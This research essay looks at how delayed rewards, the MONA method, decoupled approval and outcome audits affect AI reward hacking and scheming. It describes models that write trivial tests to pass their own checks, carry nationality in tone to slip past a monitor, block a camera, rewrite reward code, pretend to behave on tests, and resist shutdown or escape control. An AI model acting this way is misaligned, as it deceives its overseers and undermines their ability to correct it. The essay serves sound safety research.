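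A short delay before judgement doesn't guarantee short-term goals, because a longer-term goal might earn more reward. It could be simpler for the model to represent, or developers might reward plans that seem likely to increase profits ten years from now. In that case, a model with a ten-year goal could outperform models with shorter-term goals even though every reward arrives the same day.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training as a way to gain power later. He puts the chance of this at about 25% for a somewhat better than human model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own training, and has learned from human feedback on varied, long-term, real-world tasks. He suggests that training on shorter tasks might reduce the risk. His estimate is a personal judgement and covers the whole training process, so it doesn't show how much a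 longer delay would add to the risk.

There are reasons to expect the chance to be lower. Carlsmith thinks a schemer could perform worse because it has to work out why good performance helps its distant goal and keep checking for opportunities to act. Edelman makes a related statistical argument. He expects a system with a suitable short-term goal to do better in training because it can learn how to achieve that goal from every training example, whereas a system with a distant goal has to reason its way to the right behaviour during each task. This argument seems most convincing for simple, repeated tasks, since a system doing a year-long project has to plan ahead anyway.

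Experiments provide only limited evidence. In Krueger and colleagues' game, the learners had only two moves and nothing to conceal. A more direct test would give copies of one language model the same tasks, penalise tampering after a different simulated delay for each, and measure how long each copy kept up a deception after the checks stopped.

Such a test works only if the model can't tell it is a test. Carlsmith points out that schemers would pretend to be well-behaved on tests designed to reveal their motives. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is a schemer, and that a schemer fails to recognise one test in five and gives itself away. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance that the model is a schemer to about 1%. If a schemer would recognise every test, the chance is still 10% after ten passes.

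The problem is worse for models capable of long-term planning, because the most informative test would offer a real opportunity to escape human control, which could be disastrous if the model took it. A fake opportunity is safe but might not fool the model. Cohen expects a rational agent to avoid visible tampering, which raises a similar worry. Ordinary tampering poses less of a dilemma, because developers can let a model falsify a sales record on an isolated computer without much danger.

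### When the correction comes too late

Byrnes argues that some actions would leave developers unable to make any of these corrections. The agents he considers choose plans using a learned prediction of value, which the reward corrects only after the agent has carried out the plan. He gives the example of people refusing an addictive drug that would feel rewarding. They can predict that they would regret taking it, so they avoid it before the reward has any effect.

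An agent can also mistakenly predict a high reward for a plan that its reward function would punish. Usually, the low reward it then receives corrects the mistake. But if the agent's plan is to copy itself to computers outside the developers' control, or to rewrite its reward function, this correction may never happen.

Less dramatic harms can also be impossible to undo. Suppose a medical assistant begins recommending a treatment that causes permanent damage after a year, and 1,000 patients a month follow the advice. About 12,000 people will have had the treatment before the first bad result appears. If the damage appeared after a week, the figure would be about 230. Penalizing the assistant at that point can protect future patients, but it can't help those already harmed.

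Developers could discourage actions that might cause a disaster before one happens, by penalising smaller mistakes of the same kind or by simulating the disaster. But they would have to rely on the system to apply the lesson to a case it had never encountered, where a successful harmful action might leave nobody able to correct it again.

Byrnes describes the usual way of fixing agents as a loop in which developers train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. He thinks this works well now and will keep working for some time. In a reply to a reader, he predicted that AI companies would soon correct the dishonesty of models like o3 without new ideas. More than a year later, METR's findings about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol suggest his prediction was too optimistic.

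Byrnes expects the loop to fail once an agent is good enough at planning to treat being switched off as another obstacle. There might be warning signs first, such as clumsy attempts to conceal dangerous behaviour, but he fears that developers would train those away and believe they had solved the problem. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, makes the same point about an attempt to seize control that people stop in time. Giving the model a large negative reward for the attempt would probably make it "more patient and calculating", and researchers would find it harder to see the next warning.

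Cotra's scenario deliberately assumes a company that takes only basic precautions against a takeover. After the failed attempt, a more careful developer might stop using the model and find out why it happened. The scenario is therefore a reason not to rely on penalties alone, but it doesn't show that every late correction makes a system more dangerous.

### Who will control the reward later?

If developers can revise rewards long after an action, a system also has a reason to please whoever will control those revisions. Suppose a company's purchasing assistant earns 1 point for choosing the best supplier. Another supplier has a 30% chance of buying the company next year, and its managers could then award 5 points for each earlier order the assistant placed with them. The expected later reward is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, so the assistant gains by favouring that supplier now, even if the supplier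 never contacts the company.

The same reasoning applies to a government that might take over a developer, someone who might steal a model, or another AI system that might gain control of training. A promise of future reward may be easier to believe than a promise of money, because changing a number in a training record costs almost nothing.

A later reward can influence an earlier action only if the system predicts the reward and plans for it, so this concern doesn't apply to a model that merely repeats what worked in training. The prediction also has to favour one party over the others. If a rival has the same chance of buying the company and would deduct 5 points for each of those orders, the two expected revisions cancel out and the assistant goes back to choosing the best supplier.

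Developers could weaken the incentive by limiting how much anyone can revise a reward. With a maximum revision of 2 points, the takeover in the example would be worth only 0.6 points to the assistant, less than the point it earns for an honest choice. But whoever gains full control of the training process could remove the limit, so a system might not expect it to last. Developers could also stop later rewards from affecting earlier actions at all. Lindner told the podcast AXRP (2025) that this removes an agent's incentive to set up future rewards by tampering with its reward signal.

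## Is approval given in advance safer than reward given afterwards?

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), the AI research organisation Ought proposed that developers should judge the steps a system takes towards a result instead of waiting to reward the result. For example, a doctor would rate each piece of advice from an AI medical assistant when the assistant gave it, and the patient's blood pressure a year later would not affect the reward.

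The term "process supervision" now has two meanings. David Lindner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said on the podcast AXRP that some people once used it for training in which each step earns only its own rating. Later it came to mean rating each step but still training the system to maximise its total rating. A system trained in the second way can benefit from a poorly rated step that raises later ratings, so it can still gain by preparing a deception.

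### Cutting the link to later rewards

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that removes this gain. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The approval is non-myopic because an overseer judges, at the time of each action, how much it will help later. Optimization is myopic in that nothing that happens after an action affects how training treats it. (Farquhar also led the work on protecting users' preferences, and Lindner is a co-author of *MONA*.)

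Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action at step i that leads to the highest expected return up to the last step, T:

return = rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱr_T

MONA replaces this sum with two rewards for the current step:

MONA objective = immediate reward at step i + approval at step i

The immediate reward is for whatever the action achieves at once, which is often nothing. Training then works like this:

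1. The system takes an action.
2. The overseer rates how useful the action will be, without seeing what it leads to.
3. The training process makes that action more or less likely using only that step's rewards.
4. The system takes its next action, whose rewards affect only that next action.

Suppose an assistant writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which is scored on passing those tests. The numbers in this example are invented, and γ is 1.

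| Tests the assistant writes | Rating of the tests | Later score for the program | Ordinary return | MONA objective for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Trivial tests lower the reward by 0.2 points now and raise it by 0.4 later, so ordinary training favours them. MONA doesn't count the later gain, so the overseer only has to rate trivial tests slightly below thorough ones, even without realising that they are part of a reward hack.

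Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this with causal influence diagrams. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence its current situation and the rewards for that step, but not any later situation or reward. The theorem doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the first step of a trick might earn approval for an unrelated reason, or the model might have learned a harmful goal elsewhere in training.

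The theorem also does not remove the system's incentive to influence the approval itself. An assistant can flatter its overseer or exaggerate what an action will achieve. In the programming task, it can write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues call these single-step reward hacks. A multi-step hack requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

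They accept this limitation because a single step gives a system less room to deceive and is easier to check. They recommend making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a research task that takes a day, Lindner suggests letting the agent work for an hour and then judging its approach. He also says RLHF is already close to MONA, since developers usually train on one response at a time. MONA therefore offers little protection against the kind of flattery seen in GPT-4o, because a single response can flatter someone.

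### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same ratings.

The first was a programming task like the one above, with 649 training problems and 500 for evaluation. The model wrote ten tests, and a separate copy of Gemini rated whether they were valid and correct. The model then wrote a program, whose score was the fraction of those tests it passed. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

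After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on those tests. This pattern held across ten runs of each method.

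The result may be partly due to the rater. If it had scored tests only on correctness, trivial tests would have scored as well as thorough ones, and MONA would not have trained the model to favor either. Lindner thinks the rater also slightly favored thorough tests, although its instructions didn't mention thoroughness. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

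The MONA model reached roughly that score and the ordinarily trained model exceeded it, though both almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalties. The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply lowered the ordinary model's score but not the MONA model's.

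The experiment is better evidence that a later reward can produce a hidden code than that monitoring caused the model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded references to nationality, and the model still used tone. They suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality.

The third setting was a grid of 16 squares where an agent earned 1 point for each of two boxes it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to push in only one. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Approval came from the predictions of a second agent that had learned the intended behaviour.

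*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures for a neural network version, using data that the original team released. In 91.5% of cases, the ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice. The MONA agent never did, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. This confirms what the original data show, but without new training runs.

In a simpler version without a neural network, Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps of future reward the agent counted. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera. Adding random errors to the approval made very short-sighted agents incompetent, but agents with intermediate horizons, which Lindner put at something like 5 to 15 steps, still did the task without cheating. Random errors are a mild test, however, because a real overseer's mistakes tend to follow a pattern that an agent can find during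 training.

The team left a fourth setting out of the main results. They expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude in a series of auctions. The bidders tried colluding, for instance by hiding information in the size of their opening bids, but settled on honest bidding under both methods. The researchers attribute this to problems with the training set-up.

### What does it cost in performance?

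MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't try to maximise total reward. This is an advantage if the measurement is wrong, but otherwise MONA performs worse. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback with move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Go player Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant, so an agent that depended on their approval would have had trouble learning it.

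Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example makes MONA look worse than it is. Lee took the move seriously as soon as he saw it, and commentators found it unusual but not foolish. Filan thinks some of the opening moves that programs discovered are better examples, because people see their point only after playing out another ten moves or so. He suggests an experiment in which a Go program learns from the approval of a strong amateur, to see how far it can surpass its overseer.

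There is some theoretical reason to expect MONA agents to perform as well as experts. Suppose the approval for each action accurately estimates how well an expert would do by taking over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect MONA training then produces an agent that earns at least as much measured reward as the expert. The agent can beat the expert because it chooses the best-rated action at every step, while the expert may not. Lindner adds that he often recognises a good research proposal he wouldn't have thought of himself.

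Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems that might learn to evade detection. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think developers can still find and correct most reward hacking. In their example, an agent told to make money sends out ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers then train the agent against the scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compression earns no extra reward unless the overseer sees some use for it.

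### When the overseer learns from outcomes

An overseer who wants to judge actions better will want to know how they turn out, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that using this information can bring back multi-step hacking. They describe six ways to produce the approval, listed here from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Rejects plans it couldn't carry out |
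| Predicts whether the action will help if the system continues | Rejects plans whose value it can't see |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from a trick |
| Finishes the task and uses the result | The system can steer the overseer into completing a trick |
| Lets the system finish in a simulator and uses the result | Rewards any trick that works in the simulator |
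| Lets the system finish in the real world and uses the result | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect that developers should often choose the second option. They also tested a version of the fourth on loan applications. A frozen model, which training no longer changed, made a decision from each summary, and the result served as the summary's approval. The model writing the summaries soon learned again to express nationality through tone, and the frozen model acted on that tone without instructions to do so.

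An approver trained on old records could make a similar mistake even if it never saw the outcome of the action it was rating. Suppose past patients' recorded blood pressure was better when an assistant told them to keep measuring until the number looked good. The approver would then rate this advice highly as soon as a new assistant gave it. The new assistant wouldn't need to plan ahead, because the approver would already have learned that this advice leads to good readings.

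Heath tried a learned approver on the camera task. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another the probability that it belonged to cheating, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. His classifiers also learned from examples of cheating, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody can identify the cheating. The approver in the blood pressure example could learn only from the recorded result.

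### Asking about an action the system didn't take

MONA doesn't stop an action from corrupting its own rating. A simple solution is for the system to describe each action and get a rating before taking it, but then a person has to be available at every step. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method in which the system independently draws two actions from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and training uses the rating only to make the action it asked about more or less likely.

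Suppose an assistant can either do its task, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to whatever rating the supervisor gives next. The assistant currently chooses each option half the time.

| Action | Deserved rating | Average rating when the assistant is rated on what it did | Average rating with decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
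| Press the button | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

Ordinary feedback strongly favours pressing the button. With decoupled approval, pressing it inflates the ratings of the button and the task equally, so the task keeps its deserved lead of 1 point.

Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy gradients, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE. Let k be the action the system asks about, d(k) its deserved rating, c the corruption, and g(k) the change to the model that would make k more likely. Because the system draws its two actions independently, the average update is:

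average of [d(k) + c] × g(k) = average of d(k) × g(k) + (average of c) × (average of g(k))

The average of g(k) is zero, because making some actions more likely makes others less likely. The corruption therefore disappears from the average update, although it can still make individual updates noisier. This works even if the supervisor doesn't recognise tampering. Uesato and colleagues also report that standard agents tampered in a simulated 3D world built for studying tampering, while decoupled agents avoided it and still performed well.

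The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action the system might ask about, but persuasion often raises some ratings more than others. If pressing the button instead convinced the supervisor that pressing it was good, it might add 10 only to ratings of button-pressing. Pressing the button would then average 5 and doing the task 1, so training would favour the button even with decoupling. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic kinds of corruption. They also assume that the supervisor can judge an action's long-term effects accurately.

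### Who has to predict the future?

That last assumption brings back the problem that waiting for consequences was supposed to solve. A doctor who wrongly believes a treatment works will approve it every time, and a system that depends on the doctor's foresight faces the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe. For example, if an assistant emails a client, its developers could wait for the reply before judging the email, but under MONA someone has to judge it before the reply arrives.

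Supporters answer that someone has to predict long-term effects in any case, because nobody can wait a century to grade an action. If developers don't ask an overseer to do it, they must rely on a surrogate or on the system's own value function, and either may predict a high score for tampering. This is a good answer for climate policy or a patient's lifetime health. It is less convincing for the email, because the reply would provide real information after only a day.

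The overseer's predictions can also go wrong in a way that lets a long plan succeed. Filan gives an example from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which a system writes a book one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines how the book will continue. If the overseer imagines a book full of pro-AI propaganda and correctly expects it to sell, the overseer approves the first paragraph as a step towards a bestseller.

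Filan and Lindner agree that advance approval is dangerous when the overseer can foresee that a plan will succeed but not the objectionable means it will use. An overseer who can't see that the plan will succeed has no reason to approve it, and one who sees exactly how it will succeed will reject it. Lindner thinks the dangerous case is uncommon. Filan is less sure, because an agent could set up a company or a program whose goal looks fine but whose methods nobody can predict.

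Another defence is that a harmful plan needs approval at every step. If an overseer wrongly approves 20% of harmful steps and the errors are independent, a plan with five such steps gets through 0.03% of the time. But if all five approvals depend on the same mistaken prediction, the chance could be as high as 20%.

Nor does short-sighted training necessarily produce a short-sighted system, since approval for long-term effects can still favour long-term goals. For any approval rule M, ordinary reinforcement learning would favour the same actions if it used the reward:

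reward = M(this action) − γ × (highest M available at the next step)

The two methods differ when the system can interfere with the ratings. An ordinary agent gains from taking steps that lead to inflated ratings, while a MONA agent gets credit for those steps only if the overseer approves of them.

### Comparing the two remedies

| | Outcome reward | Approval in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery in one step | Pays less if the truth emerges before the reward and the system can't influence the report | Pays whenever it raises the overseer's expectations |
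| Tampering over several steps | Pays if it improves the final measurement by more than it costs | Usually pays only if each step looks good to the overseer |
| Performance beyond the overseer's understanding | Possible, but so are tricks the overseer doesn't understand | Limited to actions whose value the overseer can recognise |
| Time to feedback | As long as the consequences take, unless developers use a prediction | As long as the judgement takes, from seconds to a whole research project |

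Farquhar and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from Liang and colleagues' hindsight training. They regard sycophancy as a single-step problem and would rather tackle it by helping overseers judge better, because showing overseers the outcomes could bring back multi-step hacking. Each team tested the failure its own method is designed to prevent. The shopping assistants couldn't tamper with the outcome, and the MONA experiments had no human overseer to flatter.

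Outcome reward looks safer for an adviser that has finished its work, if its mistakes soon become obvious. But advance approval looks safer for an agent that works for months with access to the records that will decide its score, if its overseers can understand each step.

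## Should outcomes set the reward or only audit it?

Developers can also train a system on approval and use outcomes only to audit whether the approval was deserved. For the medical assistant, the doctor's ratings would be the whole reward, so the assistant would never be rewarded for a low blood pressure reading. A year later, the developers would compare the ratings with patients' blood pressure. If highly rated advice had worked no better than poorly rated advice, they would know not to rely on the ratings. MONA fits this arrangement well because it already leaves later outcomes out of the reward.

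An audit also needs fewer outcomes than training, because it only has to measure the assistant's overall performance, without identifying which actions helped. About 400 patients are enough to estimate a success rate to within 5 percentage points.

### Would a system game a measurement it never trained on?

Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether outcomes should set the reward or only audit it, in the comments on Ngo's essay about the risks of narrow AI. Ngo distinguished measurements that are cheap enough to use as training rewards from those that can only be used to check whether a deployed system is doing a good job. Many more things can be measured after deployment, because training needs feedback so often that each piece has to be very cheap. He argued that a system wouldn't game the deployment measurements, because it would never have trained on them.

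Christiano replied that this depends on what the system learned from its training rewards. Suppose it earns a reward whenever a person thinks it has followed their instructions. It might learn to follow instructions, or it might learn to do whatever the person would rate highly. *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT “narrow” or “non-agentic”*, which discusses the exchange, describes learning to seek high ratings as a failure in how a model's objective generalises. A system with that objective could try to earn a high rating in an audit it had never encountered.

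Ngo thought a system would more naturally learn to follow instructions, because it sees them but may never see its reward. For most of training, it also isn't good enough at fooling people to gain much by trying. Christiano answered that models were already responding to quirks in how people labelled their outputs.

Another commenter suggested that the main disagreement was whether an audit is closer to the training reward or to the developers' real goal. If the reward is a patient's rating after a week and the audit is the same rating after a year, an assistant that is good at pleasing patients could score well on both. A nurse's blood pressure reading is a better audit because charm doesn't affect it much. Christiano expected audits and training rewards to differ mainly in degree. Ngo expected deployed systems to get far more scrutiny than any training example, and thought thousands of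 people might spend years studying the effects of the most powerful ones.

They also disagreed about whether developers would keep the measurements separate from training. Christiano thought it realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of year-long plans, and expected people to design training methods that did well on whatever they measured later. Ngo thought that selecting systems by their results over a year was too slow to shape them much. Christiano put the odds at close to 50–50 that useful long-term consequences would be too expensive to train on.

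Ngo's argument is strongest for tricks that a system can learn only by trial and error, such as the tone that wins over a particular doctor. It is weaker for a language model that can read about the audit and work out how to pass it. Denison and colleagues trained a model on simpler exploits, and in rare cases it went on to rewrite its own reward code, which shows that gaming can spread to a new measurement. Leaving an outcome out of the reward isn't enough to protect the audit if the system can find out how the audit works and change the record.

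### Discarding the models that fail

Developers usually act on audit results. If they discard or retrain every model that fails, they have selected the model they release for passing the audit, so the audit is no longer an independent check on that model.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that discarding models that fail a test is still much safer than training models to pass it. In its example, 10% of the developers' training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one with the aims its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

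Now suppose the developers penalise failing the test during training, and a small change would let a misaligned model pass. Training will probably make that change and leave the model misaligned, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. The essay compares this to finding a French speaker by asking people to translate one phrase. Asking random passers-by works well, but a poster that announces the phrase and offers a large prize attracts people who have looked it up.

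A commenter objected that the example treats each training idea as an independent attempt. But alignment might be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Then the number of failures before a model passes matters a great deal.

| When a model first passes | Chance it is aligned, independent ideas | Chance it is aligned, ideas that all work or all fail |
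|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 50% | 50% |
| Second attempt | 50% | 10% |
| Third attempt | 50% | 1.2% |

If the developers keep trying until a model passes, one eventually will, whether or not the ideas work. Averaged over all possible numbers of attempts, the chance of ending up with an aligned model is back at 10%. Anyone judging the released model therefore needs to know how many others failed.

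The test also has to be good at telling aligned models from misaligned ones. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the rest, discarding failures raises the chance that a model is aligned to about 2%.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that ordinary training rewards already contain many imperfect measures of alignment, so developers can't keep training and testing completely separate. Some measures are more useful in training, while others are more useful if held back for testing. The measures developers leave out of training determine what they can still check afterwards. Adding the blood pressure readings to the reward might therefore improve the assistant, but it would leave developers without their best evidence for checking it.

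### Picking the highest score

Choosing the best of several models is a milder form of selection, but it still makes the winning score misleading. Suppose developers audit several versions of the medical assistant and release the one with the highest score. Their true quality averages 70 points, and each audit has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The table compares versions that are all equally good with versions whose true quality also has a standard deviation of 5 points.

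| Versions audited | Equal versions: winner's average score | Equal versions: true quality | Unequal versions: winner's average score | Unequal versions: winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 5 | 76 | 70 | 78 | 74 |
| 10 | 78 | 70 | 81 | 75 |
| 27 | 80 | 70 | 84 | 77 |

The audit helps to find a better version when the versions differ, but half of the winner's apparent advantage is still luck. The entire advantage is luck if the versions don't differ.

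The last row matches a real case. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could privately test several models on Chatbot Arena and choose which scores to disclose, which biased the published results. It identifies 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena collects visitors' immediate preferences rather than later outcomes, but picking the best of many noisy scores inflates results of either kind.

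A fresh audit of the winning version corrects for luck, because the new errors are unrelated to the old ones, but it doesn't correct for tampering. If the winner scored well by telling patients to repeat their readings until the number looked good, the same advice will raise its score again. A commenter quoted in *AI 43 functional discoveries* suggests holding back additional measurements for testing when tampering is the concern. For example, the developers could choose a version using patients' own readings, then check it against a nurse's readings that they had held back.

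This kind of selection is still much weaker than training. Choosing one of 27 versions provides at most 4.8 bits of information (log₂ 27), while 10,000 pass-or-fail rewards can provide up to 10,000 bits. This supports Ngo's view that picking systems by their long-term results doesn't shape them much. But a few bits are enough to find a version that tampers if one of the 27 already does.

### What an audit can change

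The most direct use of an audit is to decide whether to release a system or stop using it. To make that decision, developers need to know how often the audit misses a problem. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different if the test catches 60% of problems than if it catches 99%. If the test never raises a false alarm and catches 60% of problems, a 3% failure rate implies that 5% of outputs were bad, so about 1 in 50 of those that passed is bad. If it catches 99%, the figure is about 1 in 3,000. Developers can estimate the catch rate by planting known faults, though real tampering may be harder to spot.

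Audits can also show that raters are making a consistent mistake. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, people's first ratings of the assistant trained on immediate feedback had no significant correlation with how well their purchases turned out. Developers who saw that could tell raters to check product claims against the specifications. In a trial published in July 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random subset. The programmers believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster, but recorded times showed they had been 19% slower. Those tools are now out of date, so the trial doesn't show what current ones can do, but it does show that experienced users can be wrong about whether a tool helped them, even after finishing the work.

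Outcomes can correct an automatic rater too, as when Lin and colleagues updated their predictor of research results with real experiments.

Developers can also use outcomes to decide which raters to trust. Suppose two doctors each approved 200 pieces of advice, and the advice worked in 180 of one doctor's cases and 140 of the other's. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but the doctor with fewer successes may have had sicker patients. Developers should compare the doctors on the same cases before giving either one's ratings more weight.

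With these corrections, an action's outcome doesn't affect the reward for that action, but it can influence later rewards. If the assistant's advice has corrupted the blood pressure records, doctors who learn from those records will start to approve of that advice. Developers therefore need to investigate how an outcome came about before using it to teach raters.

### Deferred bonuses

Banks face a similar problem with bonuses, because a banker can earn one this year for a loan that goes bad several years later. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in several countries required banks to hold back part of senior employees' bonuses, and to cancel that part or reclaim money already paid (a "clawback") if serious problems came to light. British rules that took effect in 2015 made bonuses subject to clawback for at least seven years.

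The evidence that such arrangements improve conduct is mixed. The American bank Wells Fargo already had a clawback policy when its employees were opening accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years, but the practice continued. Its directors took back large sums from senior executives only after regulators fined the bank in September 2016. These included about $69 million from John Stumpf, the former chief executive. The prospect of losing that money didn't lead the executives to fix the problem in time, though one scandal can't show how much misconduct clawbacks prevented elsewhere.

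A personal stake in later results didn't clearly make bank executives more careful, either. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found no evidence that banks performed better in the crisis if their chief executives' incentives were more closely aligned with shareholders' interests. The executives had generally kept their shares and lost heavily. They may not have foreseen the losses, in which case a later penalty couldn't have deterred them.

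Clawbacks can also change the kind of manipulation people choose. Lilian Chan, Kevin Chen and colleagues reported in *The Accounting Review* in 2015 that American companies that adopted clawbacks did less to improve their earnings through accounting adjustments, but more through business decisions that are harder to prove improper, such as cutting research spending.

A penalty deters someone who weighs up the consequences only if its expected cost is greater than the gain:

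share of cases audited × share of fakes caught × penalty > gain

If auditors check 2% of cases and catch 60% of the fakes they check, a fake has a 1.2% chance of being caught. The penalty must then be more than 1/0.012 ≈ 83 times the gain. (If a person who is caught also has to give back the gain, the figure is 82.)

| Share of cases audited | Penalty needed if audits catch 60% of fakes | Penalty needed if audits catch 90% of fakes |
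|---|---|---|
| 2% | 83 times the gain | 56 times |
| 10% | 17 times | 11 times |
| 50% | 3.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 100% | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |

Deferred pay limits how large the penalty can be. To deter a banker who would gain £10,000 from a fake, the penalty would have to be more than £830,000, but the banker may have only £200,000 in deferred bonuses. With a £200,000 penalty, the chance of being caught has to be above 5%, so auditors who catch 60% of the fakes they check would have to check more than 8.3% of cases.

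The same calculation applies to an AI system only if the penalty affects its reward. But then outcomes are part of the training signal again, and penalising tampering found late may teach the system to hide it better. A rare, large penalty is also a poor way to train a system, because one that produces 100 fakes, each with a 1.2% chance of being caught, has a 30% chance of never receiving the penalty.

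Developers could instead apply the penalty to people, for example by holding back part of a rater's pay until an audit has checked some of the advice they approved. Raters can understand the rule in advance, so they don't have to learn it from rare punishments. But they would have a reason to hide advice that went badly, so someone else would have to choose which cases to audit and collect the readings.
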